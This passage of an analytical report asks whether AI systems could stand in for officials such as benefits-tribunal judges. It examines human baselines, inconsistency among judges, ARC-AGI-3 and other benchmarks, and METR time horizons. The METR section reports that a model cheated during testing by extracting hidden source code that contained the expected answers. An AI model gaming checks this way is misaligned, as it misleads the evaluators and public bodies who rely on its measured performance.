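Reviews suggest that careful human baselines are uncommon. A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, summarised in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), found small samples of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different sets of questions, and no reporting of uncertainty. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found similar gaps in studies that use people to mark text written by models. Of the conference papers it examined, 15% didn't report how many samples people marked and 23% didn't report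 how many people marked them. None used a statistical calculation to choose its sample size.

A buyer can fill some of the gaps in a human comparison by asking the supplier about it. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, calls for developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how their conditions differed from the model's. Developers who have no human baseline must explain why. A tribunal could ask a supplier the same questions with almost no effort.

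### Whether "human" is a fixed point

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that "human-level intelligence" has no definite meaning, a problem that better reporting would not solve. People differ in ability, education, culture and access to tools. There is no agreed list of tasks, way of adding up abilities, or fixed allowance of time and resources. Majumdar adds that even a representative person would not be a standard of generality, because human competence is adapted to a narrow range of circumstances. For instance, people fail at large-scale arithmetic that is trivial for a machine.

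He proposes writing any claim of generality in the form

AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B)

where A is the system, T is a family of tasks, μ says how often each task comes up, Π is the method of scoring and B is a budget of time, computing and tools. The proof that μ matters is short. Take a system that does well on one task and badly on another, and set the pass mark between the two scores. If only the easy task comes up, the system passes; if only the hard one does, it fails. The system itself hasn't changed. Changing the comparison group has the same effect, since a system that is right 80% of the time beats people who manage 70% and loses to people who manage 90%.

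Majumdar concludes that "human-level" is "a sociological comparison" and so cannot define AGI. He is probably right about the definition, but a public body needs such a comparison to know whether a system does the work as well as the people who do it now.

The practical solution is to specify which humans the system is compared with. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. To meet their highest profile, a system must score at the 99th percentile of this sample in every cognitive faculty. They don't use the sample's top score as the threshold because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

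Romero and colleagues want to compare AI systems with the whole world's population. They give each question a level, L = −log_B(p), where p is the share of people in the world who would answer it correctly. If B is 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested everyone in the world, so they used language models to estimate p from the results of groups that had taken the tests.

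In a test of the method, models predicted a full sample's results from those of a subgroup. On ICAR, a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by only 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international school test in mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points and correlated with the true results at only about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' raw results correlated at about 0.83, so the models' adjustments seem to have lowered the correlation. A world baseline is a reasonable research goal, but a benefits tribunal doesn't need one.

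A claim that AI reasons at a human level is clear enough for practical purposes if it names the humans being compared, provided someone other than the claimant chooses them. As Aguilera Briones points out, leaving "human" unspecified allows a developer to choose a favourable comparison group without saying so. For a governance role, the obvious group is the officials who hold it. They set a clear standard only if they decide similar cases the same way, and research on asylum and sentencing shows that officials often decide such cases differently.

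### How far officials disagree

The best-known figures come from *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007), which analysed decisions from all four levels of the American asylum system, including 140,000 by 225 immigration judges. In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of winning before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Earlier in the process, some officers at one regional office granted asylum to no Chinese applicants, while others granted it to as many as 68%. A judge's gender and previous work experience also correlated with the outcome.

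Immigration judges in the same city still differ widely in how often they grant asylum. *Immigration Court Asylum Grant Rates Cut in Half* (2025), by TRAC, a research group that compiles court records, compared judges over six years. Their grant rates ranged from 4.8% to 97.1% in San Francisco and from 2.6% to 92.4% in New York.

Such rates overstate disagreement if the judges hear different kinds of cases. TRAC's *Asylum Outcome Increasingly Depends on Judge Assigned* cautions that outcomes naturally vary because cases differ in merit. Random assignment, which Ramji-Nogales and her colleagues describe, reduces this problem, and differences in merit seem unlikely to explain a range of ninety percentage points within one court.

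Sentencing researchers have avoided the problem by giving judges identical cases. *Why different judges give dramatically different punishments* (Horan) describes a 1974 study in which 50 judges sentenced the same hypothetical heroin dealer to anything from one to ten years. *Bias Is a Big Problem. But So Is ‘Noise’* (Kahneman and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1981 study of 208 federal judges and 16 cases, in which the sentences of two randomly chosen judges differed by more than 3.5 years on average. Judges may not try very hard on written cases, since nobody goes to prison. A University of Cambridge researcher got around this by using Poland's judicial exam, in which several hundred people sentence the same crime in a six-hour paper.

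Rules can reduce the disagreement. Anderson, Kling and Stith compared judges with similar caseloads before and after the United States introduced federal sentencing guidelines. The expected difference between two judges' average sentences fell from about 17% (4.9 months) to about 11% (3.9 months). These gaps are far smaller than those in the hypothetical cases, partly because averaging over many defendants hides differences in how judges sentence individual ones.

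In 2005 the Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) compared each judge's sentencing with the average in the same city, and VICE News reports that the spread between judges had grown in 25 of the 30 cities.

### Two opposite lessons

Some people conclude from these figures that the bar for a machine is low. If an applicant's chance of asylum depends on which judge a clerk assigns, a system that treated like cases alike would remove at least that unfairness. Kahneman and his co-authors call this kind of variation noise and distinguish it from bias, which is the average error. The argument is limited because a system can eliminate noise and still be badly biased, as one that refused every applicant would be.

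Agreement with officials is also a poor measure of quality. If the two Miami judges had decided the same Colombian cases, they could have agreed on at most 17% of them, the 5% that the stricter judge granted plus the 12% that the more generous one refused. A system that always agreed with one judge would disagree with the other at least 83% of the time, and neither figure would show whether its decisions were right.

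A system can also match human decisions without examining the cases. TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026) reports that immigration judges denied 94.1% of asylum cases in June 2026. A program that denied every case would have matched 94% of those outcomes. A few years earlier, when judges were granting more than half of cases, the same program would have matched fewer than half.

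Even agreement among the judges doesn't prove that they sentence well. Law360 reports that the spread between federal judges in Oklahoma City fell from 32.1 percentage points to 6.9 while their sentences moved further from the guideline minimums. The sentences they converged on could be better or worse.

The second lesson seems stronger, because the argument for a low bar depends on it. Where the law has a right answer, officials who contradict one another must often be wrong, so a machine might well do better. But counting how often it agrees with them wouldn't show that it does. Someone has to establish the right answer separately, for example with a blind panel of senior judges.

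### Four standards for a role

Even with such a panel, a public body still has to decide how good is good enough.

*The average incumbent* is the natural standard for a replacement, but a government that appoints and removes officials can change the standard a machine has to meet. TRAC counted 279 immigration judges who were fired or resigned during the 2025 and 2026 fiscal years, against a bench of 735 at the end of 2024. Of the 743 judges who decided asylum cases in 2026, only 43% had been serving before President Trump took office. The judges who stayed also changed, with three-quarters of the 130 who were active throughout denying a larger share of cases in 2026 than in 2021.

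*The minimum for appointment* is usually a qualification. American immigration judges, for example, must be lawyers and are appointed by the attorney general, according to the Washington Examiner's *How Trump reshaped immigration court to crush asylum*. A law degree is a useful filter for people, but an exam result predicts less about a model's other work than about a person's, so passing a law exam shouldn't be enough to appoint a model.

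*The best available official* is a sensible standard where an institution could send its hardest cases to that person, but identifying that person is difficult. Suppose 24 judges are each wrong in exactly 15% of cases, and a panel marks 50 decisions by each. The judge with the best score will typically appear to be wrong in only about 6%, by luck alone. The institution would need to test her again on new cases before using her score.

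*The whole institution with its appeals* is the standard that matters most to the people affected, because it counts the wrong decisions that remain after everyone has had a chance to correct them. Here is an invented example for a tribunal that decides 1,000 appeals a year, with a system that gets 120 of them wrong:

| Standard | Wrong decisions per 1,000 | System with 120 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Average incumbent | 150 | Passes |
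| Weakest judge it would appoint | 200 | Passes |
| Best available judge | 80 | Fails |
| Institution after appeals | 90 | Fails if its decisions are final |

The average judge makes 150 wrong decisions, but a higher court corrects 60 of them, leaving 90. A system that replaced both the judge and the appeal would leave 120 people with the wrong result, 30 more than now, even though it is more accurate than the judge alone.

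Keeping the appeal might allow the system to pass. The higher court would have to correct at least 30 of the system's 120 mistakes, or 25%, whereas it corrects 40% of judges' mistakes. If it corrected only 20%, 96 wrong decisions would remain and the system would still fail. The rate could plausibly fall that far, because a system that makes the same mistake in every similar case gives an appellant's adviser no contrary decision to cite. The tribunal can't find the rate from its appeal statistics alone, since they leave out the wrong decisions that nobody challenged.

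## How well current models reason about unfamiliar problems

A panel of senior judges could score someone's decision on an appeal only after agreeing on the right answer. Puzzle designers avoid this problem because they choose the right answer themselves. They can also make every puzzle new, which makes it hard to score well from memory. The ARC-AGI series is the best-known test of this kind, and Brockman cited its third version on the day he welcomed people to the AGI era.

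### Coloured grids and games without instructions

ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize released in March 2025, is a set of static visual puzzles. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. In every pair the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be that each shape falls to the bottom and takes the colour of whatever it lands on. The actual rules often have several steps, or use a symbol whose meaning the solver must discover.

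ARC Prize tested the tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every task was solvable. People took about five minutes per task on average, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper for the next version. The best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24%, although *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) notes that competitors worked under resource limits. By November 2026, ARC Prize listed GPT-6.2, an OpenAI model newer than Astra, at 95.8%.

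Practice may explain some of that rise. Models receive the coloured grids as numbers, and in one chain of thought Google's Gemini 3 named the correct colours, though its instructions mentioned neither ARC-AGI nor the colour code. ARC Prize concluded that its puzzles were well represented in the training data. It suspects that developers, deliberately or not, have trained models on a huge number of similar puzzles.

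ARC-AGI-3 replaces the pictures with games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours and has at most five keys, an undo button and the ability to click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The instructions tell a model that it is playing a game and should win, but it has to work out what winning means, what the keys do and which object it controls. The opening level is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced.

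The designers allowed only knowledge they expected everyone to have, for example that objects persist, things fall and some things pursue goals. They banned letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". These limits keep a model from gaining an advantage from its vast training data, but they also exclude language and social convention, which make up most of a benefits appeal.

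### Counting actions

A player's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs compared with people:

S = (h / a)²

Here h is the human baseline for the level and a is the number of actions the model took. If people need 10 actions and the model needs 20, it scores 25%. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more, so the last level of a five-level game is worth a third of the total. A level the model doesn't finish scores zero. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that this rule doesn't penalize thinking time, so a model can reason for an hour before each move without losing a point.

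Low scores are easy to misread because the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that finished every level of every game but took three times as many actions as a human would score only 11%.

When ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games, it means that somebody finished each game. About ten members of the public tried each one, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. The testers came to a centre in San Francisco for 90-minute sessions and had one attempt at each game. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140, plus $5 for each game they finished. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives figures for the 25 public games that add up to 342 plays, of which 145, or 42%, reached the end. OpenAI later estimated from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48%.

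ARC Prize also changed the scoring after previewing the test. It moved the baseline on each level from the second-best player to the median player, because one lucky run could set the old baseline. The Decoder reported at launch that beating the baseline earned no bonus, but a level can now score up to 115%. ARC Prize put the combined effect at about half a percentage point.

Because of the bonus, a model can score 100% even if it does worse than the human median on a few levels, although ARC Prize describes that score as matching or beating the median on every level. For example, a model that earned 115% on the first four levels of a five-level game could take nearly 20% more actions than the median on the last one and still get 100% for the game.

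### From half a percent to nearly full marks

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

All of these scores come from games that ARC Prize keeps private. ARC Prize at first described the minimal set-up as testing without a harness. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model finished five public games that no model had beaten before.

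Other developers have since caught up. ARC Prize's results table for November lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. The table gives one figure per model and doesn't include the harness, so these scores should not be compared with Astra's 62.7%.

Cheaper and smaller models have hardly improved on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Evidently, a model that can work out a rule from finished examples can't always discover one by acting. Current models don't all reason equally well, and the one a public body can afford, or can run on its own computers, may be among the weakest.

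### What the harness contributes

OpenAI had complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how GPT-5.6 Sol lost all its private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but the oldest moves disappeared once the record passed 175,000 characters. It was like a chess player who has to work out the rules again before each turn from a list of recent moves.

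The researchers changed two settings, one to keep Sol's private reasoning between moves and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, which is unfair to Opus 5 because ARC Prize considers the public games materially easier than the private ones.

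Astra showed the same effect at a higher level. The Provider Adapter, which applies both settings, raised its best score by 37 points. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. So Astra seems to have been short of memory in the Standard harness, and more thinking before each move did not make up for it. The Next Web also admitted that its launch coverage had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. In the Standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

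ARC-AGI-3 therefore measures a model together with its memory setup. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions and the Provider Adapter to see what a model can do with the features its developer built for it, so neither of Astra's scores is the true one. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, would exclude any harness "custom-made to solve the benchmark", but accepts general settings available to every customer, as long as the results report them along with the cost.

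His distinction matters because a tailor-made harness can account for much of a model's score. A team at Duke University built one after studying three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. ARC Prize took the 97.1% as evidence that models could read the screen well enough, even though they receive it as text where people see colours. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition: Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3* takes the opposite view. The Duke result is evidence against that view for one game, but it can't settle the question for 135 games.

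A tribunal buys a whole system, so the Provider Adapter score is closer to the performance it would get. Astra did best in this test with the adapter, but the reasoning that the adapter preserves is hidden even from ARC Prize, which is a drawback for a court. In the Standard harness, the model relies on notes that anyone can read.

The run that scored 99.9% cost $18,817, less than the $26,098 for the run that scored 62.7%. The higher-scoring run cost about $340 for each of the 55 private games used to test commercial models. ARC Prize paid its human testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

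### Why ARC Prize withholds the label

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra used 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline on average, so it seems to meet that standard on these games. ARC Prize's staff had expected models to need much more exploration than people even when they succeeded, but found that once a frontier model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

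The foundation withholds the label because of the word "any". The games have fixed rules and a definite end, and a system that learns them quickly may still be slow to learn other things. The reservation is sound, because testing one family of games cannot establish a claim about every skill. It also predates the result, since ARC Prize said at launch that a saturated benchmark would not be proof of AGI. A critic could still accuse the foundation of changing its standard, especially since it had presented its human data as the "receipt" for the claim that AGI had not arrived. The launch paper does describe the gap between AI and people as "definitionally a moving target".

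### Hard mathematics

Mathematicians can also supply problems that are new to a model and have checkable answers. FrontierMath Tier 4 consists of research-level problems whose answers a program can mark. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. OpenAI reports 98% for Astra, and QbitAI, in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), reported that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated. The program marks only the final answer, so a model can earn full marks even if its argument has a gap.

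*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) tests breadth, with 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Leading models scored under 10% when it appeared in January 2025, partly because its designers had removed questions that models of the time could answer. That November, Google reported 37.5% for Gemini 3 Pro without tools and 45.8% with web search and code. All these models are well behind Astra, so their scores can't show where the frontier is now. Many of the questions also depend on specialist knowledge, so the exam is weaker evidence than ARC-AGI-3 of how well models reason about unfamiliar problems.

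The Navier–Stokes claim is a different kind of evidence, because the problem had no known answer. The Clay Mathematics Institute put it on its list of million-dollar problems in 2000. The problem is whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof that such a flow can break down. The company published the proof as a paper and in Lean, a language in which a program checks each step.

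About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier-Stokes problem for 88 hours, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*. That is about a century of running time for a single agent. People had chosen the problem and first set smaller groups of agents to work on easier ones. The headline of Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits AI, while the article's summary credits mathematicians at OpenAI.

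Mathematicians also argued about how the work began. Howlett's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reported rumours about the proof's origins and said that OpenAI denied all the allegations. OpenAI says it started work after hearing that two researchers, Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, had solved a related problem, and it recognises that they solved that problem first.

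In the days after the announcement, nobody outside OpenAI had verified the proof and the Clay Institute had not accepted it. By 22 September, the mathematicians in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believed the 166-page manuscript was technically correct but had learned little from it. "The paper is not written for humans," said Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University, who thinks it could help the field after serious rewriting.

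If the proof holds, it is strong evidence that AI systems can reach new and justified conclusions, and it would be hard to explain as recall. But mathematicians can trust an argument they barely understand only because a program can check it. A tribunal has no such program, and a refusal letter that nobody could follow would be useless to the person refused, even if the decision was correct.

### The case that models don't reason

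Sceptics start from the idea that someone who understands a problem should still be able to solve it after a trivial change. Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested this in *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) by changing the names and numbers in school arithmetic problems. Scores fell when they changed the numbers, and by up to 65% when they added a clause that sounded relevant but wasn't. For instance, when a problem mentioned that five of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average, some models subtracted those five.

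Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, also at Apple, followed this in 2025 with *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. A stack of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so ten discs take 1,023. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle didn't help.

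Alex Lawsen replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He argued that some answers were too long for the models' output limits. He also showed that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so no model could have solved them. When he asked for a program that would print the moves for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, models handled 15 discs.

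In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) then reran the tests and found that both sides were partly right. Once they left out the river crossings that were impossible to solve, models solved cases with more than 100 pairs of travellers. But the models still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight discs, too few for output limits to fully explain the failure. Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues solved it with 20 discs, making more than a million moves without an error. They used a small model, gave it one move at a time and had several copies vote on each move. As with ARC-AGI-3, much of the difference came from the system built around the model.

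These experiments showed that the models of 2024 and 2025 were easily distracted and made mistakes in long sequences, but not that they couldn't reason. Most people would also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves, and that wouldn't mean they didn't understand the rule about larger discs. Given Astra's later results, the stronger claim that language models can't adapt to new problems at all is out of date.

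A milder version of the objection still applies. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes Claude Opus 5's results on Witness, a private set of puzzle games run by Guanghan Ning. The model stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making a move, but it scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Its overall gain over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller on Witness than on ARC-AGI-3.

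Anthropic developed Opus 5 after ARC-AGI-3's format became public, and Ning thinks the pattern fits training on similar games, though his test can't prove it. ARC Prize attributes the model's lead to stronger logical reasoning. Both explanations could be right. Witness is one person's benchmark, and the result concerns a July model, so it is weak evidence about Astra or GPT-6.2. Still, the result gives a tribunal a reason to test a system on typical files and also on unusual combinations of rules, such as those that apply when an appellant moves abroad halfway through a claim.

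### What a game leaves out of a hearing

An official who takes over an unfamiliar benefit scheme has to infer how its rules work from a few examples, test her understanding and combine rules she learned separately. The ARC-AGI-3 results are good evidence that the best systems can do this when the rules are fixed and every action gets accurate feedback.

In a game, though, what the screen shows is always accurate. In a disability appeal, the appellant may say that he can't walk fifty metres while the assessor reports that he walked two hundred, and the judge has to decide whom to believe. No puzzle in ARC-AGI or FrontierMath includes a witness who might be mistaken or lying.

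An ARC-AGI-3 player who lacks information can use one action to press a key and see what happens. A tribunal judge, however, may have to decide an appeal without a missing medical letter because the surgery has closed. Every ARC-AGI-3 level has a solution, so the test gives no credit for recognising that the evidence is insufficient.

Each game also has one way to win and one measure of efficiency, the number of actions taken. A regulator drafting rules for high-interest lenders has to weigh borrowers' access to credit against the harm the loans do. That choice has no human baseline of actions because people don't agree on what outcome would count as success.

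ARC-AGI-3 most resembles public work in that the player has to find the goal. But a designer set that goal in advance, whereas when a law requires a "reasonable" adjustment, someone has to decide what the word requires and answer for the decision. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) had listed alignment, roughly whether a system pursues the goals that people intend, among the abilities the new test would demand. The launch paper leaves it out and names four components: exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning. A system could therefore score 100% by working out goals for itself without anyone having tested whether a public body would accept them.

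## How well current models plan and carry out long tasks

Much public work takes weeks, far longer than an ARC-AGI-3 game. An official who buys software for a hospital has to write the criteria, answer bidders' questions, compare the bids and defend the choice. A badly worded criterion from the first week may cause no visible trouble until a losing bidder sues. To do work like this, a model has to carry out a plan over weeks without a mistake ruining it, and it has to succeed every time.

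### How METR measures the length of a task

The best-known measure of this ability is the *time horizon*, which is the length of the tasks a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. Kwa, West and colleagues at METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025).

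METR measures the length of a task by how long people take to complete it. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to attempt each task as quickly as they can, then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For tasks without reliable times, METR uses estimates, some from experts.

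A model then attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on how much it can write. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff check suspicious ones for cheating. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026).

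Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains that the curve uses the logarithm of human time, so the step from one hour to two counts the same as the step from ten hours to twenty. One way to write it is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

P(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, and β controls how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon, h, is the task length at which the chance is one half. The 80% horizon is the length at which it is 80%.

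The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. METR also doesn't count a thousand one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one. By this reasoning, a benefits office's yearly caseload is many short tasks, while a regulation that takes months to draft is closer to one long task.

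### From two points to a whole curve

The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model's time horizon on METR's older task suite was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%.

Those two points determine the curve. At 80% the odds of success are 4 to 1, so (289 / 27)^β equals 4 and β is about 0.585. Each doubling of task length cuts the odds of success by about a third. For an eight-hour task, the odds of failure are (480 / 289)^0.585, or about 1.35 to 1, so the chance of success is 1 / 2.35, or roughly 43%.

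The same curve shows how short a task must be for a given success rate:

| Success rate required | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 95% | about 2 minutes (extrapolated) |
| 99% | about 7 seconds (extrapolated) |

The seven-second figure is unreliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could greatly change the result.

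The answer also depends on the curve used. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, a 2025 paper, raises the possibility that success decays like a radioactive material. If Opus 4.5 had a fixed chance of failing in each minute of human work, it would succeed 99% of the time on tasks of about four minutes. But that would also put its 80% horizon at 93 minutes, more than three times the measured value, so the assumption fits Opus 4.5 badly.

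Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty for AI over part of the range. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. It found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. If that holds for Opus 4.5, the model would do hardly better on a five-minute task than on a 27-minute one, and the 90% row in the table overstates its ability.

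The human times are uncertain too. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous analyst found that a systematic error in these times as large as the usual difference between people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more reliable than any one model's figure.

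### The latest figures

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and later estimates put the doubling time nearer four months. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports that the 50% horizon rose from about four minutes for GPT-4 to three hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving little to show where its limit lay.

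In May 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that "measurements above 16 hrs are unreliable with our current task suite". At 80% success, its horizon was about four hours.

Cheating makes the measurements even harder. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had run on the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such attempts. A public body would face the same problem if it rewarded a system for closing cases and the system found a way to close them without deciding them.

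METR extended its tests in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, describe these capabilities as also getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes the new tasks as much longer and more open-ended. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, The Information reported that models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that time horizons were doubling every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand and probably no more precise than the earlier ones.

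METR has acknowledged that its tasks differ from office work. Witkin lists several differences in *Against the METR graph*: a program must be able to score the result, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom tight, and mistakes are seldom punished. A regulator, by contrast, negotiates with firms on a fixed budget, and a mistake in a rule may stay in force for years. Witkin concludes that the benchmark shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That seems too strong, since a model that can finish a twelve-hour programming task can do more than one that fails after four minutes. But METR expects horizons across economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so we can't use a model's horizon on software tasks as its horizon on a tribunal's work.

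### How errors build up, and when they don't

Suppose a task has 100 steps, a model gets each step right 99% of the time, and any wrong step spoils the result. The chance of a correct result is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With 99.9% accuracy per step, it would be about 90%, and with 95%, less than 1%.

This calculation assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never repaired. Repair can change the result completely. Let e be the chance of an error at each step, c the share of errors that the model catches and fixes, and s the share of correct steps that it spoils by "fixing" them. The error rate that remains is:

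e′ = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)s

In a 100-step task with an error rate e of 1% per step, catching and fixing nine errors in ten raises the chance of a correct result from 37% to about 90%. If the model's checking also makes one in every hundred correct steps wrong, the chance drops to about 33%, which is worse than not checking.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reviews experiments with mixed results. Telling models to reconsider their answers can make them abandon correct ones. In models that answered without a chain of thought, earlier errors also made later ones more likely, so these models would do worse than the simple calculation suggests. But Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, stayed fairly accurate up to the hundredth turn when it could think first.

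Reliable feedback probably matters most for completing long tasks. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The median run took about 15 hours and must have included many failed steps, but an intruder who tries a password learns at once whether it works and can try something else. An official who accepts a forged payslip doesn't get that immediate feedback.

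### Giving the same task twice

Two claimants with identical files should get the same decision, so a public body needs to know how much a system's answers vary between runs. An average score doesn't show this, because a model that scores 50% might pass the same half of the tasks on every run or pass each task on half of its runs.

METR found that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An office could catch some of the variable failures by running each case several times and sending the ones with conflicting answers to a person. Repetition wouldn't reveal cases where the system gives the same wrong answer every time, because they would look the same as cases it always gets right.

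Newer models are still some way from consistent success on analytical work. In AA-AnalystAgent, a test that uses real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*. One question asks how much California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport, which is close to what a finance ministry might ask. If every question were equally hard, this result would imply about 91% accuracy on a single attempt, and someone would still need to check every answer.

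In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues measured 14 models on consistency and other aspects of reliability, such as whether a model copes with small changes to its instructions. Reliability had improved only slightly, even though the models had become much more capable. These models predate Astra, so the gap between capability and reliability may have changed. The 12 successful break-ins show that current models can be very consistent on at least one difficult task, although 12 runs can't rule out a failure rate of one in ten.

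### Planning on paper

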